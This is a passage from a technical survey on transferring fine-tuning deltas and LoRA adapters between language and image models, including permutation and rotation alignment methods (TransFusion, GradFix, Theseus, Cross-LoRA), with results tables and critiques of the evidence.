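| Two agents trained by reinforcement learning on different tasks (McClendon) | 0.06 to 0.10 |
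| Two points in one training run (McClendon) | 0.78 to 0.81 |

The control is a partial answer to the objection. If high dimensionality made every pair of weight changes look unrelated, the similarity between the two supervised rounds would also be near zero, but it is more than ten times the similarity between the supervised and reinforcement learning changes. So supervised and reinforcement learning changes are less alike than two changes of the same type.

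But a similarity of 0.031 is also very small. It corresponds to an angle of about 88 degrees, and McClendon describes agents with a higher similarity than that as near-orthogonal. If near-orthogonality were enough to let two changes combine freely, two sets of facts should combine about as freely as facts and a skill. The figure for two rounds of reinforcement learning is also hard to explain if the skill is a single direction in the weights. Training on different documents should then change the weights in roughly the same direction, but the two changes are almost at right angles. Since the moved vector does work, either very different weight changes can produce the same skill, or a small part that they share produces most of the effect.

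The larger problem is that changes at right angles can still interfere. In the earlier model with two weights, y = w₂w₁x, suppose new knowledge changes only w₂ and the skill changes only w₁. The cosine between the two changes is then zero, yet doubling w₂ doubles what the skill adds to the output. The error in a transfer is the cross term δᵀHτ, which can be large even when δᵀτ is zero.

Tang and colleagues also prove that orthogonal changes to one matrix produce, on average, orthogonal changes in that matrix's output. The proof assumes inputs that vary equally in all directions and covers one matrix at a time, whereas the interference in the example arises between two weights applied in sequence. Their success rates are better evidence than the cosines, but they were all measured on one base model.

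### Reasoning vectors

Four months before PaST, Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025) isolated the effect of reinforcement learning by a similar subtraction in *Reasoning Vectors*. They took two public versions of Qwen2.5 trained on the same school mathematics problems, one by supervised fine-tuning and the other by reinforcement learning with GRPO. They subtracted the supervised model's weights from the GRPO model's and added the difference to Qwen2.5-Instruct.

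| Test | 1.5B Instruct | With vector | 7B Instruct | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 45.1 | 47.7 | 55.3 | 58.9 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 54.9 | 57.1 | 76.8 | 79.3 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 25.6 | 27.1 | 39.6 | 38.1 |
| BigBenchHard (logic and other puzzles) | 6.7 | 16.9 | 27.3 | 28.2 |

Most of the gains are two to four points, from single runs. Zbeeb and colleagues emphasise larger gains, such as 4.9 points on GSM8K for the smaller model, but they measured those with "Think step by step" added to the prompt. They didn't give the unmodified model the same prompt, so the extra points may come from the prompt rather than the vector.

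Subtracting the vector had a larger effect, lowering the 1.5B model's GSM8K score to 33.4. This shows that the vector affects something the model needs for these problems. However, damaging a model is easier than improving it, and a random vector of the same size would have been a useful comparison.

The source and target models all belong to the Qwen2.5 family, and Zbeeb and colleagues list a shared pretrained origin as one condition for the method to work. The result extends the PaST finding to a target that had been through its developer's full post-training, but neither result shows transfer to a new release.

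### From Qwen2.5-Math to Qwen2.5

Tian, Li and Wang (2026), in *Growing and Transferring Pathways for LLM Reinforcement Learning*, moved the result of reinforcement learning to a different base model. Alibaba made Qwen2.5-Math by training its general Qwen2.5 models further on mathematical text. Tian and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on the mathematical model and moved the result to its ancestor, the general model. They did the same with a mathematical descendant of Meta's Llama-3.2-3B.

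They compared two ways of storing what the model learned. One was an ordinary LoRA adapter of rank 32. The other, which they call a pathway, adds new parts to the model and leaves the existing matrices alone. Each layer gets a small extra attention unit and a small extra feed-forward unit, which read the same input as the original parts and add their output to the original output. For the feed-forward part of a layer, with input Z, this gives

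$$
\text{output}=F_{\theta}(Z)+F_{\phi}(Z)
$$

where θ stands for the frozen weights and φ for the new ones. The new units output zero when training starts. Moving the skill means inserting the trained units at the same places in the target, whose layers must have matching dimensions.

Both versions trained for 500 updates on 5,585 competition problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MATH500 right after the move and after 100 more updates on the target, with the target's own weights frozen. The last column gives the score of a pathway trained on the target from the beginning for 500 updates.

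| Source and target | Target alone | LoRA moved | Pathway moved | LoRA, 100 updates later | Pathway, 100 updates later | Pathway trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B to Qwen2.5-7B | 32.1 | 34.8 | 40.9 | 41.5 | 55.9 | 73.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.6 | 6.9 | 22.6 | 12.2 | 36.9 | – |
| FineMath-Llama-3B to Llama-3.2-3B | 3.9 | 4.5 | 9.6 | 6.1 | 9.8 | 9.7 |

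Transferred LoRA adapters helped very little. On the 7B model, the adapter gained 2.7 points, about a twelfth of the gain from training LoRA directly on that model. The pathway gained 8.8 points, about a fifth of the gain from direct training. The pathway was already stronger before the transfer, scoring 63.8 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B compared with the adapter's 58.0, but that gap is too small to explain the whole difference.

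The general 7B model reached 73.0 with a pathway of its own, higher than the mathematical model did. The moved pathway fit it poorly, so Lin and colleagues' suggestion that weak bases can't use a moved delta doesn't explain its trouble here. When Tian and colleagues inserted copies of the moved pathway one after another, the 7B model's score rose with each copy, from 39.5 with one to 53.3 with four. The 1.5B model did best with two copies, and the Llama model got worse after the first. Some moved skills therefore seem to change the model in a useful direction, but too weakly, which agrees with the finding in ReLoRA that old adapters worked better when amplified.

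With further training on the 7B model, the pathway reached 56.2 after only ten updates and then hardly changed. Tian and colleagues report no run in which a new pathway trained on the target for the same ten or 100 updates. The old training may have provided a very effective warm start, but without that comparison one can't tell how much of the rise it caused.

It is also unclear how much of the moved skill was new to the target. Tian and colleagues sampled eight answers to each problem. The unmodified Qwen2.5-7B got 32.1% of single answers right but solved 76.8% of the problems at least once in eight tries. The pathway raised the first figure by 8.8 points and the second by only 3.2. Much of the benefit therefore came from the model more reliably giving answers it could already produce. Agents need this reliability more than most systems do, but the tests included no tools or tasks requiring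 more than one reply.

### The missing test on long tasks

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have moved a delta from one base release to another and scored the result on long agentic tasks, although suitable benchmarks exist. In SWE-bench, an agent fixes problems in real code repositories. In Terminal-Bench, it completes tasks on a command line, and in tau-bench, it serves simulated customers under a company's rules. Several other benchmarks involve browsing the web. The closest experiments each lack either the transfer between base releases or the long agentic tasks.

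| Experiment | Did the base change? | What the test required |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | Yes | Single tool calls |
| Qwen2.5-Math to Qwen2.5 (Tian and colleagues) | Yes | One answer to a mathematics problem |
| PaST (Tang and colleagues) | No | Short tool-use tasks, with at most five turns in training |
| Merged AppWorld agents (McClendon) | No | Tasks across several simulated apps, with up to 40 interactions in training |

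McClendon's experiment comes closest to testing long tasks. He trained one agent on AppWorld's easiest tasks and another on its middle level, both from Qwen3-8B, and combined their deltas on that base. The base completed 6.6% of 168 test tasks, the two agents completed 12.5% and 13.7%, and the combined models completed 14.3% and 15.5%, depending on the method. An agent trained on both levels together completed 16.1%. The differences among the trained models could be due to chance, but all of them beat the base. Agentic deltas can therefore remain useful after being averaged with each other, at least on the base they were trained from. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (Yuan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) likewise combined agents for coding, tool use and memory that were all trained from one base, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

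Developers who want long-task agents on several base models normally train each model separately. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes giving two models the same supervised training on about 430,000 recorded agent runs, then testing them on SWE-bench with limits of 200 to 250 turns. To reduce this training, *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (2026) proposes that companies keep a registry of weight differences, apply them to each new release, and store tests for comparing versions. It has no results of this kind to support the proposal.

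*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that training a model directly with reinforcement learning raised its success rate by 14.6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and by 4.7 points on SWE-Bench Pro. On the harder Terminal-Bench 4, the model went from solving none of the 66 tasks to solving five. Nobody has measured whether applying a delta from an older base model to a new one could produce the same gains.

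There is some reason to hope that tool use and reasoning learned by reinforcement learning can be moved between base models, because the weight changes behind such gains can be tiny. Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, trained a LoRA adapter on 1,590 successful coding runs by a stronger model. The adapter changed the affected matrices of Nvidia's 120-billion-weight Nemotron-3.5 by about 0.003% of their size and raised its Terminal-Bench 2.1 score from 60.7 to 69.1. However, they used supervised training rather than reinforcement learning, and tested the adapter on the same model it was trained on.

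But a small delta isn't necessarily easy to move. If τ shrinks to a tenth, the cross term and the benefit both shrink to a tenth, so the error is just as large relative to the benefit. The size of a delta is also a poor guide to its value. *PRISM* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning changed the weights by nearly the same amount whether it started from a plain base or from one with additional mid-training, although the resulting models performed differently. It suggests that the difference comes from where the weights changed. The records of a reinforcement learning run may prove easier to reuse than its weights, since *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) shows that they can train a different model.

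Small deltas also run into a practical obstacle that has nothing to do with how well two bases match. Computers store weights with limited precision. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring values are roughly 0.4% to 0.8% apart, and rounding erases any change smaller than half that gap. In the adapter that Sandha and colleagues trained, the median change was 1.5% of a gap. They measured what remained after adding it permanently to two official releases of the same model:

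| Release of Nemotron-3.5 | Share of the adapter's change lost to rounding |
|---|---|
| BF16 | 66% |
| Mixed 8-bit and 4-bit | 93% |
| The 4-bit matrices in that release | 100% |

The change that survived rounding also pointed in a rather different direction from the original change in the BF16 release, with a cosine similarity of about 0.26. Sandha and colleagues avoided this damage by rounding the weights at every training step, so the adapter learned changes that still worked after rounding. An adapter they trained in the usual way on the same data lost most of its benchmark gain when they merged it.

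Anyone who merges an old agentic adapter into the weights of a compressed new release could therefore see no effect and conclude that the skill doesn't transfer, when rounding had erased the adapter's changes. Applying the adapter separately while the model runs avoids that loss, so a fair test of transfer would need to include this method too.

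## Models of the same shape trained separately: matching their internal coordinates

In nearly all the successful transfers so far, the target descended from the source or shared an ancestor with it. If a developer pretrains the same architecture again from random starting values, the old delta still has the right shape but may change the wrong units.

### Swapping two units

In a small example, the source network has two inputs, a and b, and two hidden units. Each unit receives one input, passes it on if it is positive and otherwise outputs zero. The network multiplies each unit's result by an output weight and adds the two products. The target network has the same units in the opposite order. Fine-tuning the source raises the output weight for a from 3 to 4, so the delta for the two output weights is (1, 0).

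| Network | Unit 1 receives | Unit 2 receives | Output weights | Output for positive a and b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | a | b | 3, 1 | 3a + b |
| Source after fine-tuning | a | b | 4, 1 | 4a + b |
| Target | b | a | 1, 3 | 3a + b |
| Target plus delta | b | a | 2, 3 | 3a + 2b |
| Target plus reordered delta | b | a | 1, 4 | 4a + b |

The two bases compute the same function, but the delta strengthens a in one and b in the other. Swapping the delta's two numbers before adding it fixes this.

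This freedom to reorder units is called permutation symmetry. Let P be a permutation matrix, which reorders a list without changing its values. For a hidden layer with incoming weights W₁ and outgoing weights W₂, the function stays the same if

$$
W_1' = PW_1,\qquad W_2' = W_2P^{\top}
$$

The first change reorders the units, and the second reorders the next layer's input weights to match. A delta has to go through the same two changes.

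*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) calculated that a plain network with three layers of 512 units has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ equivalent orderings of its units. Two separate training runs will practically never end in the same ordering.

### Git Re-Basin

Ainsworth and colleagues wanted to average separately trained networks, so they looked for the ordering of one network's units that best matched the other's. They tried three methods. The first runs both networks on the same inputs and pairs units that respond similarly. The second needs no data and pairs units with similar weights. The third learns the ordering by training; it gave the best results but took far more compute.

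In weight matching, reordering the units in one layer also changes the incoming weights of the next, so the best pairing in each layer depends on the others. No efficient method is known for finding the best overall solution, so Ainsworth and colleagues solve one layer at a time while holding the rest fixed, and repeat until nothing changes. This takes seconds to minutes.

After matching, averaging two wide image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, caused no rise in loss. On the larger ImageNet, matching lowered the error barrier by only 67%, and narrow networks also kept a barrier. So reordering explains part of the difference between separately trained networks. The rest may come from real differences in what they learned, or from rearrangements that a permutation can't express.

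### Realigning a delta before adding it

In *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, Rinaldi and colleagues applied the same idea to deltas. Their method, TransFusion, compares the two base models, finds an ordering that brings the source close to the target, and reorders the delta accordingly:

$$
\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{target}}+\lambda\,\pi(\tau)
$$

Here π stands for all the reorderings together. The method uses only the models' weights, and the same matching can be reused for every delta trained on the same source model.

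Each unit in the feed-forward layers has a row of weights. TransFusion takes the dot product of every source row with every target row, which is large when the rows are similar. It then uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total dot product.

Attention layers are harder to match because their units work in groups called heads. Each head compares tokens using its own block of rows, so a reordering that mixes rows from different heads changes what the layer computes. TransFusion therefore matches whole heads first, pairing those with the most similar singular values. These values measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions, and they don't change when rows or columns are reordered. TransFusion then matches the units within each pair of heads by dot products.

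The last difficulty is the residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output. The values in the input and output must be in the same order, or the sum combines unrelated numbers. Rinaldi and colleagues reorder the input on the residual path so that the rearranged source model still computes its original function.

They tested this on two versions of CLIP ViT-B/16, a model that matches images with text. One was pretrained on the CommonPool collection and the other on DataComp. They fine-tuned the CommonPool version on satellite images (EuroSAT), textures (DTD), traffic signs (GTSRB) and house numbers (SVHN), and moved each delta to the DataComp version at full strength. The table gives accuracy in percent.

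| Added to the target | EuroSAT | DTD | GTSRB | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.0 | 47.5 | 43.4 | 46.0 |
| Delta unchanged | 41.4 | 47.4 | 38.0 | 24.0 |
| Delta reordered by Git Re-Basin | 50.0 | 46.6 | 44.2 | 46.8 |
| Delta reordered by TransFusion | 54.0 | 47.7 | 44.5 | 49.6 |

Reordering the delta mainly stops it from doing damage. On a separate test of general image recognition, the unchanged house-number delta lowered accuracy by 16 points and the reordered one by half a point. But reordering transfers little of the skill. The fine-tuned source models scored well above 95% on every dataset except textures, so even on EuroSAT, the best case, the reordered delta closed only about a tenth of the gap to them.

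The reordering helps more when some data is available. Rinaldi and colleagues used ten labelled images per class to learn a separate scaling factor for each layer. House-number accuracy rose to 56.5% with the reordered delta but was still only 30.0% with the unchanged one.

### GradFix: keeping the parts that agree with the gradient

GradFix, the method that Rinaldi and colleagues propose in *Gradient-Sign Masking*, leaves every number of the delta where it is and discards those that would raise the target's loss. For each of a few labelled examples, it computes the gradient of the target's loss. The examples then vote on each weight, and the majority decides whether raising or lowering that weight would reduce the loss. If g is the resulting estimate of the gradient, the rule is

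$$
\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{target}}+\lambda\,(m\odot\tau),\qquad
m_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if }\tau_i\text{ and }-g_i\text{ have the same sign}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}
$$

If the signs are right, every number that remains lowers the loss to first order, so a small enough λ can't raise the loss. Rinaldi and colleagues also prove that the vote becomes reliable as examples are added. If each example has the right sign with probability p, the majority of N examples is right with probability at least 1 − exp(−2N(p − ½)²). With p at 0.6 and ten examples, the bound guarantees only an 18% chance that the majority is right, so the support for using very few examples comes from the experiments.

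In those experiments, the source CLIP models were pretrained on DataComp and the target models on LAION-2B. The figures are average accuracies over the four datasets above and RESISC45, a set of aerial scenes.

| Method | Images per class | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 (larger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target alone | 0 | 54.4 | 58.5 |
| Delta unchanged | 0 | 54.8 | 59.0 |
| TransFusion | 0 | 55.7 | 59.0 |
| One training step | 1 | 59.9 | 65.9 |
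| GradFix | 1 | 64.5 | 69.7 |
| One training step | 50 | 66.3 | 75.3 |
| GradFix | 50 | 68.2 | 74.3 |
| Full fine-tuning | all | 94.7 | 95.3 |

With one image per class (ten of the 27,000 in EuroSAT, for example), GradFix closed about a quarter of the gap to full fine-tuning. More data added only a few points. Rinaldi and colleagues also needed a labelled validation set to choose λ. The best values of λ for the image models were between 0.2 and 0.7.

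It is hard to say how much of this gain comes from the old fine-tuning. One variant gave every number in the delta the sign indicated by the gradient, so the delta supplied only the size of each change. With one image per class, the smaller model scored 64.2%, almost the same as with the normal rule, so the old delta's own signs contributed very little. With signs taken from a fully fine-tuned target instead, the variant reached 92.9%, close to full fine-tuning. That version is useless in practice because it requires the training that the transfer is meant to avoid, but it shows that most of the skill depends on signs that only the target can provide.

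As a control, they replaced the delta with random numbers of the same mean and spread and applied the same mask. Accuracy rose only from 54.4% to 54.8%, which they take as proof that the real delta carries useful structure. It probably carries some, but the random numbers may have been added at an unsuitable strength. An ordinary training step, which like the masked random numbers moves weights in the direction the gradient indicates, gained over five points from the same images. Shuffling the delta's own numbers within each matrix would have been a better control. The comparison with training is also lenient, because it allowed only one step at a fixed learning rate, and someone with 50 labelled images per class would train for longer.

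### Rotations instead of reorderings

A reordering matches each unit with exactly one other. Separately trained models may instead represent the same information in different mixtures, so that one unit in the source corresponds to a combination of several in the target. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, allow for this with a method called Theseus, which also works between some models of different sizes. It runs both bases on the same inputs and finds the rotations that best turn the source's internal activity into the target's, one for the inputs of each matrix and one for its outputs. It then rotates the delta:

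$$
\tau_{\text{new}}=T_{\text{out}}\,\tau\,T_{\text{in}}^{\top}
$$

On two ViT-B/16 models with different pretraining, the average gain over eight image datasets was 0.3 points for the unchanged delta, 1.1 for TransFusion, 10.8 for GradFix and 11.1 for Theseus. GradFix and Theseus each used one image per class. Full fine-tuning gained 32.0 points. Theseus also needs less tuning. With the delta at full strength, it scored 71.2%, while GradFix scored 54.5%, below the unmodified target's 60.3%. Theseus finds the rotations without gradients or labels, so its result is better evidence than GradFix's that a delta holds something transferable once the coordinates match.

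Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, reached a similar conclusion about whole models. Reordering alone often left an error barrier between separately trained transformers. When they also allowed rotations, they found paths with little or no barrier between vision transformers and between GPT-2 models. They averaged complete models and did not transfer fine-tuning between them.

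### What has been shown for language

Language models may be the harder case. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) observes in its survey of alignment methods that vision models seem easier to align. The language tests of TransFusion, GradFix and Theseus are also few and small:

| Method | Models | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | Text encoders of two CLIP models | Four sentence classification tests | Gains of 2.5 to 6.5 points |
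| GradFix | T5 v1.1 to FLAN-T5, base size | Five tests of whether one text supports another | Average rose from 43.5% to 58.5%, against 89.4% for full fine-tuning |
| Theseus | Flan-T5 to T5 v1.1 | Summarization | Score 36.5% higher than the unmodified target's, in relative terms |

CLIP's text encoder turns a caption into a list of numbers and can't write text. With the TransFusion delta, it scored 56.7% on SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative. That is not far above guessing. The T5 tests are closer to ordinary language modelling, but Google made FLAN-T5 by training an existing T5 model further on instructions. Because the two models are related, the results provide little evidence about models pretrained separately.

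None of these experiments involved tool calls. GradFix could in principle use a few recorded agent runs as its labelled examples, taking the gradient for each token the agent wrote. But an agent's skill is spread over thousands of such tokens, and a method that closes a quarter of the gap on traffic signs would probably produce an agent that fails most long tasks.

### Which rearrangements modern language models allow

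Most current open-weight language models differ from CLIP in how they normalize the residual stream, the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer and that every layer reads and adds to. CLIP and GPT-2 use LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the list and then rescales it. Llama and Qwen models use RMSNorm, which only rescales:

$$
\text{RMSNorm}(h)_i=\gamma_i\,\frac{h_i}{\sqrt{\tfrac1d\sum_j h_j^2}}
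$$

Here d is the length of the list and γᵢ is the learned factor, or gain, for coordinate i. (Real models add a tiny constant under the root.) *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that this difference changes which rearrangements leave a model's function unchanged.

With both gains at 1, RMSNorm turns the list (3, 1) into about (1.34, 0.45). Flipping the sign of the first number leaves the squares unchanged, so RMSNorm turns (−3, 1) into about (−1.34, 0.45), and only the first output changes sign. LayerNorm turns (3, 1) into (1, −1) and (−3, 1) into (−1, 1), so flipping one input changes both outputs.

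Sweeney's theorem generalizes this. With RMSNorm, one can reorder the coordinates and flip the sign of any of them, provided the surrounding weights change to match. With LayerNorm, one can reorder them but can only flip all the signs together. Other rotations fail for RMSNorm because they mix coordinates with different gains. Methods that use rotations avoid this problem by first folding the gains into the neighbouring matrices.

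A method that only reorders coordinates, as Git Re-Basin does, is incomplete for Llama and Qwen. To demonstrate the consequence, Sweeney randomly reordered the coordinates of a copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B and randomly flipped their signs, which left its behaviour unchanged. Sweeney then moved a LoRA adapter for SST-2 from the original model to the scrambled copy.

| Adapter on the scrambled copy | Qwen2.5-1.5B | TinyLlama-1.1B |
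|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5 | 74.0 |
| Unchanged | 62.2 | 77.0 |
| Reordered, signs ignored | 52.3 | 79.5 |
| Reordered, with signs | 94.4 | 95.0 |
| Original model with adapter | 94.5 | 95.0 |

Sweeney knew the correct rearrangement here. Finding it from the models' activity must also account for signs, because a flipped coordinate is negatively correlated with its true partner, so ordinary matching avoids pairing the two. On scrambled models with 7 and 8 billion weights, ordinary matching found about half of the reordering, while matching by the absolute value of the correlation found all of it.

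Real releases that were trained separately don't compute the same function, so their coordinates may have no exact match. Sweeney compared Qwen2-1.5B with Qwen2.5-1.5B, which he described as products of distinct pretraining runs, and tried to predict one model's activity from the other's. On new text, the best reordering of coordinates, with sign flips allowed, had an R² of −0.72, worse than always guessing the average. A rotation reached 0.15, and an unrestricted linear map reached 0.47. Only 15 of 1,536 coordinates had the same partner and sign in all four sets of text, two from Wikipedia, one of mathematics problems and one of programming tasks. The two models share some structure, but reordering units doesn't capture it, so a method like TransFusion would have little structure to use.

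This seems to conflict with the results of Gu and colleagues, who moved specially trained adapters from Qwen2-7B to Qwen2.5-7B with almost no loss and described the model update as continued pretraining. But Sweeney tested only the versions with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, and Alibaba may have produced the 7B model differently. If so, the kind of change can differ between sizes of the same release, and each size has to be checked.

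With Sweeney's matching, anyone who has the weights can check whether a new base is related to the old one, which can't be determined from its published configuration. Models that descend from a common base keep all or nearly all of their coordinates in place. The matching found 96% of coordinates in place between Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and all of them between the base and Instruct models. DeepSeek's small reasoning model matched its parent, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, in every coordinate but matched Qwen2-1.5B in only 0.2%.

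Even when two models' internal coordinates match, a skill may not transfer. Sweeney moved SST-2 adapters unchanged between Qwen2.5-1.5B and its math version. The adapter trained on the math model raised the general model's accuracy from 54.9% to 84.4%, but the one trained on the general model raised the math model's accuracy only from 63.0% to 65.4%, and realigning it did not help.

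## Moving low-rank adapters between model families

Sweeney could attach an adapter from one Qwen model to another because their matrices were the same size. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models usually differ in width (the length of the list of numbers passed between layers), number of layers and vocabulary, so an adapter from one family often won't load on a model from another. Since 2025, several groups have tried to convert the adapter before loading it.

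### What the conversion has to match

In a LoRA adapter, A detects patterns in the input of one of the base model's matrices, and B adds something to that matrix's output. If the source's inputs are lists of 2,048 numbers and the target's are lists of 3,072, a rank-16 adapter has an A with 16 rows of 2,048 numbers and needs one with 16 rows of 3,072. The converted adapter has the form

$$
A'=A\,M_{\text{in}},\qquad B'=M_{\text{out}}\,B
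$$

M_in maps the target's input features to the source's, so that A can detect the patterns it was trained to detect. M_out maps the source's output features to the target's. An adapter is easier to convert than a full delta because these maps only have to be accurate for the 16 patterns that A detects and the 16 that B adds.

The method also has to decide which target layer gets each source layer's adapter. With 28 layers in the source and 24 in the target, some source layers have no counterpart, and layer 10 of one model may perform the same function as layer 8 of the other. The method has to match attention heads too. Different vocabularies are less of an obstacle than for a full delta, because most adapters don't change the token matrices. But two models with different vocabularies split the same sentence into different tokens, which makes their activity harder to compare token by token.

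### Matching by weights alone

Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *LORA-X*, restricted the adapter during training to make it easier to move later. The restriction relies on singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as W = UΣVᵀ. Each column of V is an input direction, the matching column of U is the output direction that it produces, and the matching number in Σ is the strength of the connection. A LoRA-X adapter keeps the r strongest directions of the source matrix and learns only changes to their strengths:

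$$
\Delta W_s=\tilde U_s\,\Delta\Sigma_s\,\tilde V_s^{\top}
$$

With r at 320, that is 320 numbers per matrix. The adapter takes up 0.16 megabytes, compared with 34 for an ordinary rank-32 LoRA on the same image model. It can strengthen or weaken connections that the base already has, but it can't connect an input direction to a new output direction. Like the Trans-PEFT adapters of Gu and colleagues, LoRA-X doesn't help with an adapter already trained in the ordinary way.

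To move the adapter to a matrix of the same size, LoRA-X projects it onto the target's singular directions:

$$
\Delta W_t=U_tU_t^{\top}\,\Delta W_s\,V_tV_t^{\top}
$$

The transfer needs both sets of weights but no data or further training. The published code keeps all of the target's singular directions, so if the target matrix is square and has no zero singular values, U_tU_tᵀ and V_tV_tᵀ both equal the identity matrix and the formula returns the old update unchanged. For these matrices, success depends on the two bases already being close, as with an ordinary delta.

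LoRA-X measures closeness by the overlap between the two matrices' singular directions:

$$
\Phi=\frac{\lVert U_s^{\top}U_t\rVert_F^2}{n}
$$

The numerator adds up the squared dot products of all pairs of directions, and n is the number of directions. The result is 1 when both sets span the same space. This measure also helps pair layers. When Farhadzadeh and colleagues moved adapters from the image generator Stable Diffusion XL to SSD-1B, a smaller model distilled from it, one block of SSD-1B overlapped by less than 0.4 with the block at the same position in the original. A block three places later in the original was a much better match, so they used that block's adapter. They left out blocks with no good match.

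Their main tests use image-generation adapters that teach a model to draw in a certain style. Most of their tables compare the moved adapter with one trained directly on the target, but leave out the target without an adapter. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, includes that baseline. The scores below come from HPSv2, an automatic measure of image quality and how well the image fits the prompt.

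| Target and style | No adapter | LoRA-X trained on the target | LoRA-X moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD Efficient, blue fire | 0.238 | 0.296 | 0.307 |
| Realistic Vision, blue fire | 0.279 | 0.331 | 0.332 |
| SD Efficient, paintings | 0.284 | 0.298 | 0.292 |
| SSD-1B, origami | 0.271 | 0.244 | 0.269 |

The blue-fire results look like real transfer. The origami result would be hard to interpret without the first column, because the moved adapter seems to beat the trained one but scores almost the same as no adapter at all. HPSv2 evidently doesn't give higher scores for origami.

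The follow-up paper therefore also measures style, as the distance between the target model's images and those it makes with an adapter trained directly on it. For origami on SSD-1B, the distance was 0.239 with no adapter, 0.197 with an ordinary LoRA copied across, and 0.025 with the paper's new method, ProLoRA. ProLoRA, which works on ordinary adapters, splits the update into a part within the source matrix's singular directions and a part outside them, and moves each part separately. In another test, adapters taught the model to draw a particular dog or backpack. On a measure of likeness to the real object, SSD-1B scored 0.352 with no adapter, 0.501 with ProLoRA and 0.539 with a directly trained adapter, so the moved adapter provided about four fifths of the benefit.

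These are good results, but the targets are close relatives of the sources. SD Efficient is a pruned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, and SSD-1B is a reduced version of Stable Diffusion XL. Farhadzadeh and colleagues also turned the overlaps into a transfer cost between 0 and 1, which was below 0.5 within each of these two families and higher between them. They leave transfer between language model architectures to future work. Their only tests on text moved adapters from a version of TinyLlama trained on 3 trillion tokens to one trained on 2.5 trillion. On dialogue summaries, the text-overlap score was 0.346 for a trained adapter, 0.343 with ProLoRA and 0.321 for a plain copy. They report no score for TinyLlama without an adapter, so it is unclear how much of the 0.343 the adapter contributed.

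### Llama, Qwen and Gemma without data

Xia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-LoRA*, extended the projection to language models from different families, again without data or training. They take the strongest singular directions of both matrices, up to 320, and look for linear maps that turn the source's directions into the target's:

$$
\hat P_U=\arg\min_P\lVert PU_s-U_t\rVert_F^2,\qquad
\hat P_V=\arg\min_P\lVert PV_s-V_t\rVert_F^2
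$$

With Ũ = P̂_U U_s and Ṽ = P̂_V V_s, they then project the old update:

$$
\Delta W_t=\tilde U\big(\tilde U^{\top}\Delta W_s\tilde V\big)\tilde V^{\top}
$$

As printed, the last formula works only for matrices of equal size, because Ũ has as many rows as the target matrix while ΔW_s has as many as the source. Applying the two maps directly gives a version that fits any sizes:

$$
\Delta W_t=\hat P_U\,\Delta W_s\,\hat P_V^{\top}=U_t\big(U_s^{\top}\Delta W_sV_s\big)V_t^{\top}
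$$

A more serious problem is that the alignment step gives an exact match for any two models. Because the columns of U_s are perpendicular and have length 1, P = U_tU_sᵀ turns them into U_t with no error, and it would do so even if one of the matrices held random numbers. The map pairs the source's strongest direction with the target's strongest, the next with the next, and so on, without checking whether the tenth direction in a Qwen matrix has anything to do with the tenth in a Llama matrix. The algorithm doesn't check whether the layers correspond either. It pairs matrices that have the same name and layer number and skips any without a partner.

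Xia and colleagues tested four small instruction-tuned models on four multiple-choice benchmarks: the easy and hard sets of ARC (school science), OpenBookQA (also science) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation). The table gives each model's average accuracy.

| Target | No adapter | Adapter trained on the target | Adapter moved by Cross-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70.0 | 71.5 | 70.8 |
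| Gemma-2-2B | 69.5 | 70.1 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78.1 | 78.4 | 78.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70.6 | 71.6 | 70.8 |

Across all 16 results, the moved adapters raised scores by 0.5 points on average and the trained ones by 0.8. Thirteen of the 16 scores with a moved adapter are within 0.4 points of the score without one, and on OpenBookQA three of the four models' scores did not change. The moved adapters' results are therefore close to those of an adapter that did nothing.

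The main exceptions are on the hard half of ARC, where Gemma rose from 71.4 to 75.2 and Llama from 68.4 to 70.7. The test has about 1,000 questions, so Gemma's gain is too large to dismiss as chance. But it is also larger than the gain from direct training, which is odd if the adapter is a damaged copy of a trained one. Xia and colleagues suggest that some source models learn a task better than the target would. The source does matter, since adapters from Qwen2.5-3B changed Gemma's scores on three of the tests by an average of only 0.01%.

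The Cross-LoRA paper also compares its method with a crude way of moving an adapter from Qwen2.5-1.5B to Llama, which is to resize the adapter's matrices by interpolation, as one would resize a photograph. This scored 68.2 on the hard questions, slightly worse than no adapter. On the easy ones it scored 83.2, almost the same as Cross-LoRA's 83.3 and better than the directly trained adapter's 82.3. Interpolation could not plausibly preserve a skill, so differences of about a point on these tests mean very little.

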